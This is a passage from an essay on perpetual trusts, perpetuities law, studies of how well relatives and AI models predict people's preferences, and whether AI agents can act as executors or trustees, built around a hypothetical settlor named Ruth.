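The lives in being can be those of people with no connection to the property. In February 2023, shortly before the state of Florida replaced its members, the board of the district that governs the land around Walt Disney World signed a declaration that restricted what the district could do, in Disney's favour. The declaration was to last forever or, if that broke the rule against perpetuities, until 21 years after the death of the last of King Charles III's descendants who were alive on the date of the declaration.

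The King then had seven living descendants, two sons and five grandchildren. The youngest, Princess Lilibet, was born in June 2021. If she lives to 95 and outlives the others, she will die in 2116, and the period will end 21 years later, in 2137. A grandchild born in 2024 would not extend it. Lawyers choose royal families for such clauses because they are large and their births and deaths are easy to trace. Disney agreed in a settlement with the district in March 2024 that the declaration was void.

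### From lifetimes to centuries

Since nobody can know when the last of a group of people will die, reformers proposed fixed periods. A model American statute of 1986 gave interests that would fail the traditional test 90 years to vest. Judges would wait to see whether an interest vested in that time, rather than strike it down at the outset because it might not. More than half the states adopted the statute. England and Wales changed to a fixed period of 125 years under a 2009 Act.

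Many American states then went much further. Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had abolished the rule by 1983, and Delaware did so in 1995 for trusts of property other than land. *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2006) quotes an official summary of the Delaware bill, which said that the earlier repeals had given those states "a competitive advantage over Delaware" in attracting trusts. Seventeen more states followed within ten years, often after lobbying by local banks and lawyers.

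By 2014, according to Waggoner, 19 states and the District of Columbia allowed private trusts to last forever, and eight more states allowed between 360 and 1,000 years. Some states have lengthened their limits since. Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* says that Texas has extended its period to 300 years. Minnesota raised its limit from 90 years to as many as 500 for trusts created from August 2025, according to *Uniform Trust Code; Changes and Updates* (Davis 2025), a summary for the state's House of Representatives. Gislason's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*, a law firm's guide to the change, says that more than 30 other states allow trusts to last longer than 90 years. That figure would include a state with a 100-year limit, so it is only a rough guide to how many states allow trusts to last for centuries or forever. Faegre Drinker's *Updates to Minnesota Trust Law*, from another firm, says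 more cautiously that Minnesota has joined the majority of states in letting trusts control property well into the future.

Some of these statutes may be invalid. Nine state constitutions ban perpetuities, but five of those states have statutes allowing perpetual trusts. *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* (Horowitz and Sitkoff) argues that the bans cover such trusts because they serve the same function as an entail, an old arrangement that kept land in one family for generations.

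### The tax that made long trusts attractive

Before 1986, rich American families could avoid estate tax by giving each generation only a right to income for life. When a daughter died, her right ended, leaving nothing to tax, so her children received the property tax-free. Congress closed this gap with the generation-skipping transfer tax, which applies the highest estate-tax rate to transfers that skip a generation.

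Congress also exempted a certain amount for each giver, originally $1 million. Cronan's *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* puts the 2023 figure for a married couple at just under $26 million. Once the exemption covers a trust, the trust's growth is exempt too. Congress set no time limit on the exemption because it assumed that state law would eventually end the trust. In a state without the rule against perpetuities, the exemption can last as long as the trust does.

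The savings can be very large. If a family loses 40 per cent of a fortune to tax at each of three deaths, it keeps about 22 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). An exempt trust with the same investments would be more than four times as large. According to a report that Cronan cites, South Dakota trust companies managed over $367 billion by the end of 2020, though not all of that was in perpetual trusts.

### Did people want control before they wanted the tax saving?

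Schanzenbach and Sitkoff used the years before the tax to test whether perpetual trusts are evidence that many people want to govern their families forever. A person can create a trust in another state and choose that state's law, so people who wanted lasting control could have sent their money to Idaho or Wisconsin. If many people wanted such control, those states should have held more trust money than similar states that kept the rule.

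The data came from the annual reports that banks and other institutions sent to federal regulators. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff had no data from before Idaho and Wisconsin abolished the rule, so they compared each of the two with every other state from 1969 to 1984, adjusting for income, population and the year. This table counts only the statistically significant differences.

| Measure | Idaho | Wisconsin |
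|---|---|---|
| Trust assets per person | Ahead of 3 states, behind 16 | Ahead of 23 states, behind 6 |
| Average size of a trust account | Ahead of 7 states, behind 14 | Ahead of 3 states, behind 30 |
| Total trust assets | Ahead of 4 states, behind 9 | Ahead of 17 states, behind 8 |

Wisconsin did well on two of these measures, but mostly against states in the South and the Great Plains. It was not significantly ahead of its neighbours Illinois and Minnesota on either. Delaware, which still had a perpetuities limit, had about $16,400 more in trust assets per person than Idaho after the same adjustments. In South Dakota, the average account size showed no obvious jump after the state abolished its perpetuities limit in 1983.

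Once the tax existed, abolishing the rule did attract trust money. In an earlier study, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found that abolition increased a state's trust assets by about $6 billion on average between 1986 and 2003, and its average account by about $200,000. They estimated that roughly $100 billion moved because of abolition. States that taxed the income of out-of-state trusts saw no noticeable increase, which also suggests that people wanted the tax saving.

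The comparison for the earlier period has weaknesses. Only three states had abolished the rule, and two of them, Idaho and Wisconsin, taxed the income of trusts from other states, which might have deterred people even if they wanted lasting control. Few lawyers may have known that perpetual trusts were possible. Having to use a distant bank could also have discouraged people, though Delaware was already attracting money from outside the state in the early 1970s.

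Scotland is another useful comparison because it has never had the rule. When the English Law Commission asked Scottish lawyers for a 1998 report, they could name very few perpetual private trusts. They said trusts lasted about 100 years at most in practice, and few clients asked for long ones. The survey was small and informal, but its results are consistent with the American figures.

Some people do want to control their families for generations. Joshua Tate studied the websites of American firms that sell perpetual trusts, and found that they also promised to protect money from descendants' bad judgment. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff point out that firms might say this to reassure clients who dislike the idea of a perpetual trust. Their results show only that before 1986 too few people went out of their way to get lasting control for the effect to show up in the figures.

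An agent should therefore be careful with "forever". Ruth may have considered what it means, or she may have just used the obvious word for a scholarship with no planned end. The evidence bears more directly on her grandson's condition than on her scholarship, because it mainly concerns family trusts, and people have long set up charities to last indefinitely. It also comes from a time when lasting control meant paying lawyers and trustees. If people could get that control by typing one sentence to an agent, many more might ask for it without wanting it very much.

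### A trust with 100,000 beneficiaries

Waggoner calculated how the number of beneficiaries would grow in a trust that benefits all of a person's living descendants. He assumed that every couple has two children, that generations are 25 years apart, that three generations are alive at any time, and that no two descendants have children together. The person starts with two children and four grandchildren. The number of living beneficiaries *t* years after the person's death is then 7 × 2^(*t*/25), which doubles every 25 years.

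| Years after death | Living beneficiaries | Genetic relationship of the youngest generation to the settlor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 112 | 1.6% |
| 150 | 448 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 7,168 | 0.02% |
| 350 | 114,688 | 0.002% |

The real numbers would be lower if distant cousins had children together, or if some branches of the family took their share out of the trust. They would be higher if people lived longer. But even a much smaller family would soon consist mostly of strangers. Samuel Hinckley died in Massachusetts in 1662. If he had left a perpetual trust for his descendants, Barack Obama and George W. Bush would be among its beneficiaries.

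Waggoner expects such a trust to become expensive to run and to produce endless disputes, since every beneficiary could sue the trustee. Its wording would also become outdated. Nobody who wrote a trust in 1650 could have said whether "descendants" included adopted children or the children of surrogate mothers. An AI agent could keep track of 100,000 people more cheaply than a bank could, but it would still have to decide who counts as family in cases Ruth never considered.

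If her scholarship pays for one student a year, it will still do so in 2400, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to it.

### Two younger generations, or narrower remedies

In 2010, members of the American Law Institute voted unanimously to call the movement towards perpetual trusts "ill advised". They also proposed a new limit. Waggoner, who drafted it, explains that a trust should end by the death of the last beneficiary who is no more than two generations younger than the settlor. A family trust could then support the settlor's children and grandchildren for life and pass whatever is left to the great-grandchildren.

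The proposal counts grandchildren born after the settlor's death, whom the traditional rule would leave out. It also sets a deadline for the trust to end, rather than for rights to vest. If a trust went on too long, a court would change its terms to fit the settlor's plan as closely as possible rather than declare it void. Waggoner thinks the average period would stay about the same. The proposal has no legal force unless legislatures or courts adopt it.

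Shepard (2012), in *Which the Deader Hand?*, calls the proposal misguided. He argues that the old rule dealt largely with problems that modern law has solved in other ways, such as conditions that prevented anyone from selling property. Some problems remain, but he considers the rule too crude for them and would prefer a narrower remedy for each.

He is right about sales, because a modern trustee can usually sell a house or shares and invest the money elsewhere, so a long trust need not keep any particular property off the market. Well-drafted trusts also often let each generation decide whether to pass its share on outright. Dobris, in *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities*, adds that the public has become less worried about large fortunes and more willing to see advantages in institutions that last forever.

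However, somebody has to ask a court for a narrow remedy. Ruth's grandson would have to find a lawyer, prove that the condition had become harmful and perhaps wait years for a decision. Two centuries later, each of several thousand beneficiaries would have little reason to pay for a case that helped all the others. A fixed limit is cruder, but it protects people who cannot afford to sue. It helps most in family trusts with strict conditions, and much less in trusts whose trustees already have wide discretion.

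### Why charities may continue forever

Charitable trusts have never had to end within the perpetuities period. Waggoner considers this tolerable because these trusts must benefit the public and courts can use cy-près to redirect the money when a purpose becomes outdated. A family trust has neither safeguard in the same form, since it exists to benefit particular people and cy-près applies only to charities.

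Generosity to strangers is not enough to make a trust charitable. In *Marsh v. Frost National Bank* (2004), a Texas court considered a will that ordered trustees to sell some property, let the proceeds grow for 346 years, and then give a million-dollar trust fund to every American aged 18 or over. The court held that this was not a charitable purpose, so the gift broke the rule against perpetuities.

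Ruth's scholarship would normally qualify, because educating students from the general public is a charitable purpose. It would probably not qualify if she limited it to her own descendants. A charitable gift that depends on an uncertain event in the distant future must still generally satisfy the rule, unless the money is passing from one charity to another. Ruth avoids this problem because her scholarship starts when she dies.

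The exemption means that the law would let Ruth's scholarship continue forever, but this does not settle whether her agent should keep following her terms. Theories that count fulfilment as good for her do not imply a time limit either, because a wish for an endless scholarship does not weaken with age. Any limit must be based on what Ruth could know or what she could fairly ask of people living later.

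### What could justify a time limit

Hobhouse argued for a limit on the ground that people should control property only for those they know. The traditional period of lives in being plus 21 years fits this argument poorly, because Disney could measure it by the lives of people who had nothing to do with Florida. The Institute's limit fits better, although it includes grandchildren whom the settlor never met.

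Applied strictly, this argument would give the scholarship no time at all, because Ruth will probably not know even the first student. That seems wrong, because knowing someone matters most when we impose a burden on them, as Ruth does when she tells her grandson where to live, and the students can decline the money. She may, however, know the college well. If the youngest teacher she knows there is 30 when she dies and retires at 65, then by this argument any instruction that relies on her opinion of the college would bind for about 35 years. That would not be a reason to end the scholarship itself.

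The loss of relevant knowledge is a better reason to limit how long a scholarship's terms bind. The legal historian Brian Simpson wrote that landowners should not tie up land "for periods outside the range of reasonable foresight". Barton Leach, a law professor who spent much of his career trying to reform the rule against perpetuities, observed that nobody who died in 1866 could have foreseen the following century. Jonathan Macey has replied that settlors know this and will allow for it in their terms. Some settlors do, but Pulitzer's ban on selling his newspaper shares made no exceptions.

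How far ahead people can see depends on the subject, so this argument does not lead to a single term. Ruth might reasonably choose a course for the next 10 or 15 years and a college for the next 30 or 40. She could be confident for much longer that some students in her county will need money. An agent could learn that employers no longer want shorthand, but it could not give Ruth a chance to reconsider. When a term runs out, it is therefore sensible to review that part of the instruction and keep the rest.

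Fairness between generations is the most demanding of these arguments. Ruth Deech, an English lawyer, pointed out in 1981 that if one owner had complete freedom to tie up property, the people who inherited it would never have the same freedom. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, thinks perpetual trusts are creating an American aristocracy (*States’ Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says*, ABA Journal). She objects partly because heirs of these trusts can stay rich for generations without paying the tax that other heirs pay.

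Fairness requires that later people have about as much freedom as earlier ones, not that every gift end quickly. A rule that lets everyone bind property for the same limited period meets this requirement. If a generation is 25 years, Ruth could insist on her terms for about that long, close to the 19 years Jefferson calculated for public debts. After that, living people would choose how to use the fund.

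This is a strong argument against tying up most of a country's wealth but a weak one against a single scholarship, which leaves nearly all other wealth free and benefits later generations. Fairness might give those generations a reason to change the course or the college after 25 years, but not to stop helping students or give the money to Ruth's relatives.

Ruth could account for all this by telling the agent to keep to her chosen course for 15 years and her chosen college for 25, with living trustees reviewing each choice when its period ends. For the general purpose of helping local students, she could use the traditional period. If her grandson is 25 when she dies and lives to 85, that period would end 21 years after his death, or 81 years after hers. The trustees could then use the money for any kind of education, and the fund could still carry her name. If Ruth refused any review and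 insisted on the same course at the same college forever, the agent's operator should tell her, while she can still look for someone else, that it will not promise this.

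## How well anyone can tell what an absent person would want

Suppose Ruth's chosen college closes eight years after her death, and she never said what should happen then. If the agent sticks to her words, it has to stop paying. If it tries to do what she would have wanted, it has to guess. She might have preferred another college nearby, the same course somewhere else, or help for the students whose studies the closure interrupted. Surrogate Foley made such a guess when he decided that Joseph Pulitzer had cared most about his family's income, and nobody could ask Pulitzer whether Foley was right.

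The best evidence about such guesses comes from medicine, where relatives often have to decide for patients who can no longer speak for themselves.

### Relatives as predictors

When a patient can't decide, doctors usually ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test how well relatives do this, researchers describe an imaginary illness to people who can still answer and ask whether they would want a treatment. They then ask each person's relative, separately, to predict the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, quote a scenario in which someone has spent months in a coma after a stroke and will probably never wake up, and the question is whether this person would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped.

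*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and others, 2006) reviews 16 studies that tested how well a patient's next of kin or chosen surrogate could predict the patient's treatment choices. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, most of them about treatment that would keep the patient alive. The surrogates predicted 68 per cent of the choices correctly. Those chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference.

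A later review of research on dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with results from 33 to 100 per cent. It also gives more reason to think that discussion helps, since relatives in one of its studies predicted better after listening to the patient talk about their values with a researcher. Ordinary family conversations may help less. *I Wish I Knew*, an article about older couples, suggests that such conversations only make relatives less likely to say that they don't know.

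A figure like 68 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how much people's choices differ. In a stroke study with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and relatives about four choices, and the relatives predicted the patients' answers correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. But on at least three of the choices, always guessing the patients' most common answer would have been more accurate. The last column of this table is calculated from the study's counts of what patients chose.

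| Choice | Relatives correct | Commonest answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

Researchers correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if relatives agree with patients only as often as they would by chance. In the first row, nearly everyone wanted the drug, so chance would produce about 95.1 per cent agreement. Kappa is therefore (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1), or 0.18. For the fourth choice, which was about a different kind of trial, kappa was slightly below zero.

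When relatives in this study were wrong, they more often expected a refusal from a patient who would have accepted. For the standard trial, 34 relatives made this mistake and 18 made the opposite one. For clot removal, the numbers were 17 and 9. Other treatments might produce a different pattern. The relative's own outlook is one likely source of error. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes people who believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside, and suggests that differences in attitudes to risk may explain some of the mistakes.

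Shalowitz and colleagues compared relatives' predictions of what patients would want with those of a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule assumes that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and not otherwise. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and relatives were right in 78.4 per cent. Both figures are above 68 per cent, probably because the scenarios were easier. Relatives who had known the patient for years were therefore, on average, no more accurate than a rule that contains no information about the patient's character or beliefs.

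### People who disagree with themselves

A correct prediction can also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30 per cent of patients changed theirs unpredictably. An agent that remembered everything Ruth had ever said would still not know whether she would have changed hers.

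People's answers to the same questions vary even over a fortnight. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave 1,052 American adults questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of attitudes, and repeated them two weeks later. The participants gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. Few can have changed their minds about religion or family life so quickly, so much of the variation probably came from haste, or from indecision between two answers that seemed about equally good.

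An instruction that Ruth gave once is like a single answer to a survey. If she gave the same instruction three times, several years apart, the agent would have much better evidence that she meant it. These results also give a fair standard for testing any predictor, since nobody should expect it to match Ruth's answers more often than she would herself if she were asked again.

### AI models of particular people

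Park and colleagues applied this standard to AI simulations of their participants. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. In the latest version of the experiment, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the transcript and the person's answers to other survey questions, then asked it to answer as that person would. Its answers matched the person's 72.8 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3 per cent of the time, so the simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between that method and the participants' own consistency.

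The simulations did much worse at economic games, in which participants made choices with real money, such as how much to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than the 0.28 error from assuming that everyone would make the average choice. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 from one occasion to the next. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money is involved. This seriously limits Ruth's agent, because three of her four instructions are about giving money away.

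Other researchers have had less success even with opinions. The *Twin-2K-500* (2025) dataset contains over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions each. Models built from these answers scored 71.72 per cent on held-back questions, while the people themselves scored 81.72 per cent when they answered again.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. They scored each prediction by its closeness to the real answer, so predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. Models given a person's full record averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only 14 basic facts, such as age, income and religion, and 0.734 for models given no information about the person. The correlation between predicted and real answers across people was about 0.20, so a model's prediction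 that Ruth would be keener on something than her neighbour would be only weak evidence that she was.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* how a model can score well with little information about any individual. If the average answer to a question is 60 out of 100 and Ruth's answer is 70, a model that answers 60 for everybody is only 10 points off for her. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average answer for everyone beat the language models.

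They therefore looked at how far each person's answers departed from the average. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, 61 per cent of this variation persisted and the rest was noise. Most of the lasting variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The models recovered about a tenth of these lasting, specific preferences, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent. Giving the models more background about the person or switching to another model helped little. Training models on human answers made them worse at this task in both cases tested.

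These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations clearly did better than guessing the most common answer. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) also reports a fairly high correlation of 0.59, based on 500 people and 183 questions from a long-running German survey. Differences in models and scoring may explain part of the conflict, but how relevant the record is to the question probably matters too. The German survey covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, so many of the answers the models were given may have been closely related to the ones they had to predict. Park and colleagues found that their interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten.

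Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within one dataset. The specific preferences that the model recovered accounted for 13.4 per cent of the variation on ten questions about government policies, but only 0.4 per cent on 29 other questions. They caution that this does not show whether the records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. An ordinary statistical method extracted more from the same records, but it first had to be trained on other people's answers to each question, and no such answers will exist for a question like what should happen to Ruth's scholarship.

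### Predictors for patients

Some ethicists want to use such models in hospitals. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a proposal to train a language model on information about one patient, such as the patient's own writing, to predict which treatments that patient would choose. They have not yet completed a detailed prototype. In support, they cite an interview-based experiment in which, they report, a model was about 85 per cent accurate, close to people's own consistency. This appears to be an earlier result from Park and colleagues. If so, the 85 per cent is the model's accuracy divided by people's own consistency, and the share of answers the model got right was lower.

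Starke and colleagues describe the closest thing to a working system in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used information hospitals are likely to hold, and a third added more about the person's preferences. The highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent. All three versions were more accurate than the participants' partners, although the accuracy is close to what other studies have found for relatives.

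*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that personalised predictors face the dilemma in its title. The tests on survey answers suggest why this dilemma might be hard to avoid. If Ruth wrote about the question, the agent can read what she wrote, and if she wrote nothing related to it, a model of her will mostly predict what people in general would want. But a predictor might still help in cases between these two, because a person's letters and messages may contain clues that no relative would have time to find and put together. Park and colleagues' interviews helped to answer some questions without stating the answers, which suggests that such clues are fairly common.

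### When nobody can correct the guess

A model of a living person can be corrected when its predictions are wrong. Earp and colleagues admit that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who has lost capacity. Even patients who recover may not give the answer they would have given before the illness. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors on people who are still competent, including some who are close to losing capacity. Ruth's agent could test its predictions with her while she was alive, but only on questions that somebody had thought to ask.

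Errors can also accumulate after Ruth's death. Suppose the agent guesses correctly 70 per cent of the time, and each decision about the scholarship builds on the one before. The chance that five guesses are all correct is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The problem would be worse if the agent treated its past decisions as evidence of what Ruth wanted, because an early mistake would support later ones. The agent should therefore keep what Ruth said separate from what it has inferred.

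The record of what a person thought also goes out of date, and better models would not remove this problem. The Chinese education adviser Zhang Xuefeng, who helped families choose universities and degree subjects, died on 24 March 2026. Developers soon used his books, interviews and speeches to build AI personas that gave new advice in his style. In *His Name, Their Judgment*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) analysed 115 posts about these personas on the social network Xiaohongshu, along with some of the comments. They did not test the quality of the advice, but the discussions illustrate the problem.

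One commenter expected the persona's knowledge to be obsolete in "one or two years", because admissions rules and job prospects keep changing. The creator of one persona proposed to collect other people's experiences, rewrite them in Zhang's style and train the model on them. This would keep the advice current, but the judgments in it would be other people's, and with each update the developers would decide more of what Zhang appears to think.

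In 2060, Ruth's agent might have to decide whether a course taught entirely by AI counts as going to college. Her messages from the 2020s would contain little about this, so most of the answer would have to come from the agent's general knowledge. If the agent explained its decision in Ruth's voice, her grandson might find it harder to object, since he would seem to be arguing with his grandmother. The agent should instead give its reasons in its own name and quote whatever Ruth actually said.

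A persona's answers can also reflect what its user wants to hear. One commenter who had tried a Zhang persona said it expressed the user's existing inclination in Zhang's style. If trustees consulted a model of Ruth about the scholarship, their wording of the question might affect the answer more than anything she had believed.

### Why a correct guess is not permission

Even a perfect prediction would not settle what the agent may do. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what a patient would have decided from the moral claim that others should act accordingly. Relatives do not always accept the moral claim. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of an algorithm that predicts patients' preferences. The other five said they would not use one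 because they decided by what was best for the patient. A common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Shalowitz and colleagues also ask whether patients care more about what is decided or who decides. A patient may want a daughter she trusts to decide, even if an algorithm would predict her wishes more accurately.

What Ruth wanted also differs from what she would have wanted. She never had a wish about a college that opened after her death, so the agent does not frustrate one by ignoring the college. Those who think that fulfilled wishes are good for people have to start from something she did want, such as helping local students, and ask which choice best serves it. The promise likewise depends on what she actually told the agent. If she told it to use its judgment when circumstances changed, it has her permission to act on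 an honest guess, even one that turns out to be wrong. If she gave it no such discretion, predicting that she would have agreed does not give it permission.

Ruth can turn many of these predictions into instructions while she is alive. Earp and colleagues mention Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a predictor could draft someone's advance directive for them to correct. The agent could likewise list things that might go wrong with the scholarship and what it thinks she would say about each. Whatever she approves becomes her own decision. Her corrections would show how far to trust the agent's other guesses, and on which subjects it needs a human trustee. She should write some answers before seeing the agent's draft, since she might otherwise accept a plausible suggestion without much thought.

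Some gaps will remain, and the agent should consider who would be harmed if it guesses wrong. If it picks the second-best college to replace one that has closed, students still receive an education. But suppose Ruth's grandson starts spending his weekdays in another city, and it is unclear whether he still meets her condition for an allowance. Even if the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would have said he doesn't, stopping the allowance carries a 30 per cent chance of taking away money she wanted him to have. It should keep paying him unless she made her view clear, because he would be harmed by a mistake that she could never correct.

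## AI agents as executors: what the law allows and what designers propose

Even if Ruth's agent could predict her wishes perfectly, it would lose its authority as an ordinary agent once it had notice of her death. It would still have her passwords and could move her money, but would have no legal right to carry out her last three instructions.

The rule follows from what agency is. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the official commentary on the American rules, which assumes that a principal can always assess the agent's work, give new instructions and revoke the agent's authority. A dead principal can do none of these things. Other rules in the American Law Institute's summary rest on the same idea. A principal can revoke an agent's authority even after agreeing not to. Authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably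 conclude that the principal would no longer agree. For example, if Ruth's brother started using her money to sue her, the agent should probably stop paying him without waiting for her to cancel the payments.

The payments to her brother fit these rules while Ruth is alive and competent. She has asked not to hear about them, but she can demand the records or cancel the instruction at any time.

Under California's *Probate Code section 4304*, people who act in good faith under a power of attorney, without actual knowledge that the principal has died, still bind the principal's successors. So if Ruth died on Sunday and a human agent who had not heard the news paid her brother on Monday, her heirs could not undo the payment just because she was dead. A Michigan court held in *In re Est of Eugene T Capuzzi MD* (2004) that a principal's death does not revoke what an agent has already completed.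 It is harder to say when software has "actual knowledge" of a death. An agent that never looked for the news could go on paying for years, so its designers should make it check whether the principal is still alive.

Some powers survive the death of the person who granted them. If Ruth borrowed money from a friend and gave the friend the power to sell her car on default, her death would not cancel that power, because the power protects the friend's claim to repayment. None of her four instructions secures a debt.

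Wills and trusts do not depend on Ruth staying in control, so to make her last three instructions legally effective, she needs someone who can be an executor or trustee.

### Whether software can be an agent in law

The official commentary also denies that a computer program can be a principal or an agent, and describes programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that the commentary limits this claim to "at present", which leaves room for a different rule as technology improves. The commentary also cites only one article in support, although other scholars had already argued the opposite.

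Scholars still disagree about whether agency law can apply to software. Matthew Scherer argues that agents are already expected under agency law to use their intelligence and sometimes to depart from their instructions. Anthony Bellia thinks that a relationship between a person and a bot would be unrecognizable as agency. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, explains that the rules require an agent to be a person, meaning anything that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties, which includes a corporation but not a dog. Powell wants the law to recognize software as a person if it can handle events its programmers did not anticipate.

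Desai and Riedl oppose this because software cannot consent to a relationship and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it. They would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, for example by training AI agents to be loyal to their users. They also point out that an AI agent cannot buy anything unless the seller's system accepts its orders. Ruth's bank could provide a similar check after her death, because the end of an agent's authority also takes effect against other parties once they have notice.

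This dispute matters a great deal for who pays when an agent makes a mistake, but settling it would not solve Ruth's problem. If the law treated her software exactly like a human agent, its authority would still end when she died. If the software is only a tool, it is probably more like a regular bank payment she set up and left running, and her executor would have to decide whether to stop it.

### Why software cannot be a trustee

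The Ontario law firm Hull & Hull writes in *Robo-Executor* that an AI system cannot administer an estate in the province, partly because an executor may have to swear an affidavit or answer questions under oath. Another reason is that Ontario law counts human beings and corporations as persons, but not software. The firm expects AI to help with accounts, deadlines and letters to beneficiaries while a human stays responsible.

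In *AI and trusteeship*, Brown reaches the same conclusion about English trusts and argues that the law should stay this way. English trustees may delegate some of their functions, but the law assumes they delegate to people or companies that can take responsibility. Brown would let AI keep records and calculate each beneficiary's share, but not decide anything that requires discretion.

One of Brown's examples is a 1987 case about a company that owned a hotel in Torquay, worth about £3 million. A man had left 46/80 of his shares in it to his wife and the rest to five other people. When she died, the person who inherited her estate asked the trustees for her shares. The judge refused, because a majority holding would have been worth more than 46/80 of the total. The trustees had to sell all the shares on the open market instead.

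Brown thinks such decisions are beyond AI's current abilities but cites no test of this. The extra value of a majority holding is ordinary financial knowledge, and a current model could easily point it out, so the case gives little reason to keep AI out of such decisions.

Brown's argument about accountability is stronger. In 1887 the House of Lords made trustees pay for losses from their careless investments, but software has no money of its own. Brown also stresses that trust law appeals to a trustee's conscience, for instance by forbidding trustees to profit from their position even when nobody else could have taken the opportunity.

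However, the law can make someone answer for software without treating the software as a person. Brown mentions Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which shifts responsibility for accidents from drivers to insurers, software developers and manufacturers while a car is driving itself. Parliament could similarly make the company that operates an AI trustee responsible. Anselmo Reyes, one of the scholars Brown criticizes, thinks AI could become an acceptable trustee with help from human "protectors", and that it would be cheaper and more consistent than a person.

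Ruth's grandson might even find an AI easier to challenge in one respect. English trustees generally do not have to give reasons for their discretionary decisions, so a human trustee could stop his allowance without explanation. The AI's operator could promise to record every reason the system gave and show him the record. Those reasons might not be what produced the decision, which is Brown's worry about opaque systems, but they would give him something to dispute.

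### Who can make a trustee obey

Human trustees can also ignore their instructions, so somebody needs the right to take them to court. Under the traditional beneficiary principle, a private trust must have identifiable beneficiaries who can enforce its terms. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that this rule was always meant to ensure that someone with a legal claim was watching the trustee.

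The law now allows many exceptions, including trusts for pets and for frozen human remains. Crawford thinks it most likely also allows a trust to maintain an AI companion forever. A human trustee would pay to keep the companion running, but the companion could not sue if the trustee stopped paying. If Ruth set aside money to keep her own agent running, the agent would be unable to sue for the same reason.

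Some of Ruth's four instructions are easier to enforce than others. Her brother has no claim to future payments, since Ruth can stop them whenever she likes. Her grandson can sue if a trustee wrongly withholds his allowance, but he is unlikely to complain if the trustee keeps paying after he moves out. Only someone who gains when the allowance stops, such as a niece who will receive what is left, has a reason to enforce the condition. The scholarship is charitable, so a public official can usually step in. Nobody has a right to have the diaries destroyed, so Ruth would have to give a friend the power to insist on it. An agent could help that friend by reporting what the executor had done, but it could not bring the case itself.

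Crawford worries that trusts without beneficiaries give settlors more freedom at the expense of people with enforceable rights, and leave trustees with too much power. Her proposed remedies include stricter duties, more oversight, time limits and caps on how much money such a trust can hold. A small fund for destroying the diaries would easily satisfy these limits, unlike one for keeping Ruth's agent running forever.

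### An AI trained by the settlor

*Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025) describes a way to give software a trustee's power without making it a trustee. Murphy, an American estate lawyer, developed the idea with his colleague David Hirsch. A settlor would train an AI on emails, texts, social media posts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions, so that it could decide as the settlor would have.

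Murphy accepts that software probably cannot be a trustee under current law, because most American states require a trustee to be an individual or one of certain kinds of company. He suggests making a limited liability company the trustee, with a human as its manager. The company's operating agreement could require the manager to follow the AI's directions, though the AI could also have a smaller role.

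| Arrangement | What the AI does | Who can stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Tells a human trustee what the settlor would probably have wanted | The trustee, who can ignore the advice |
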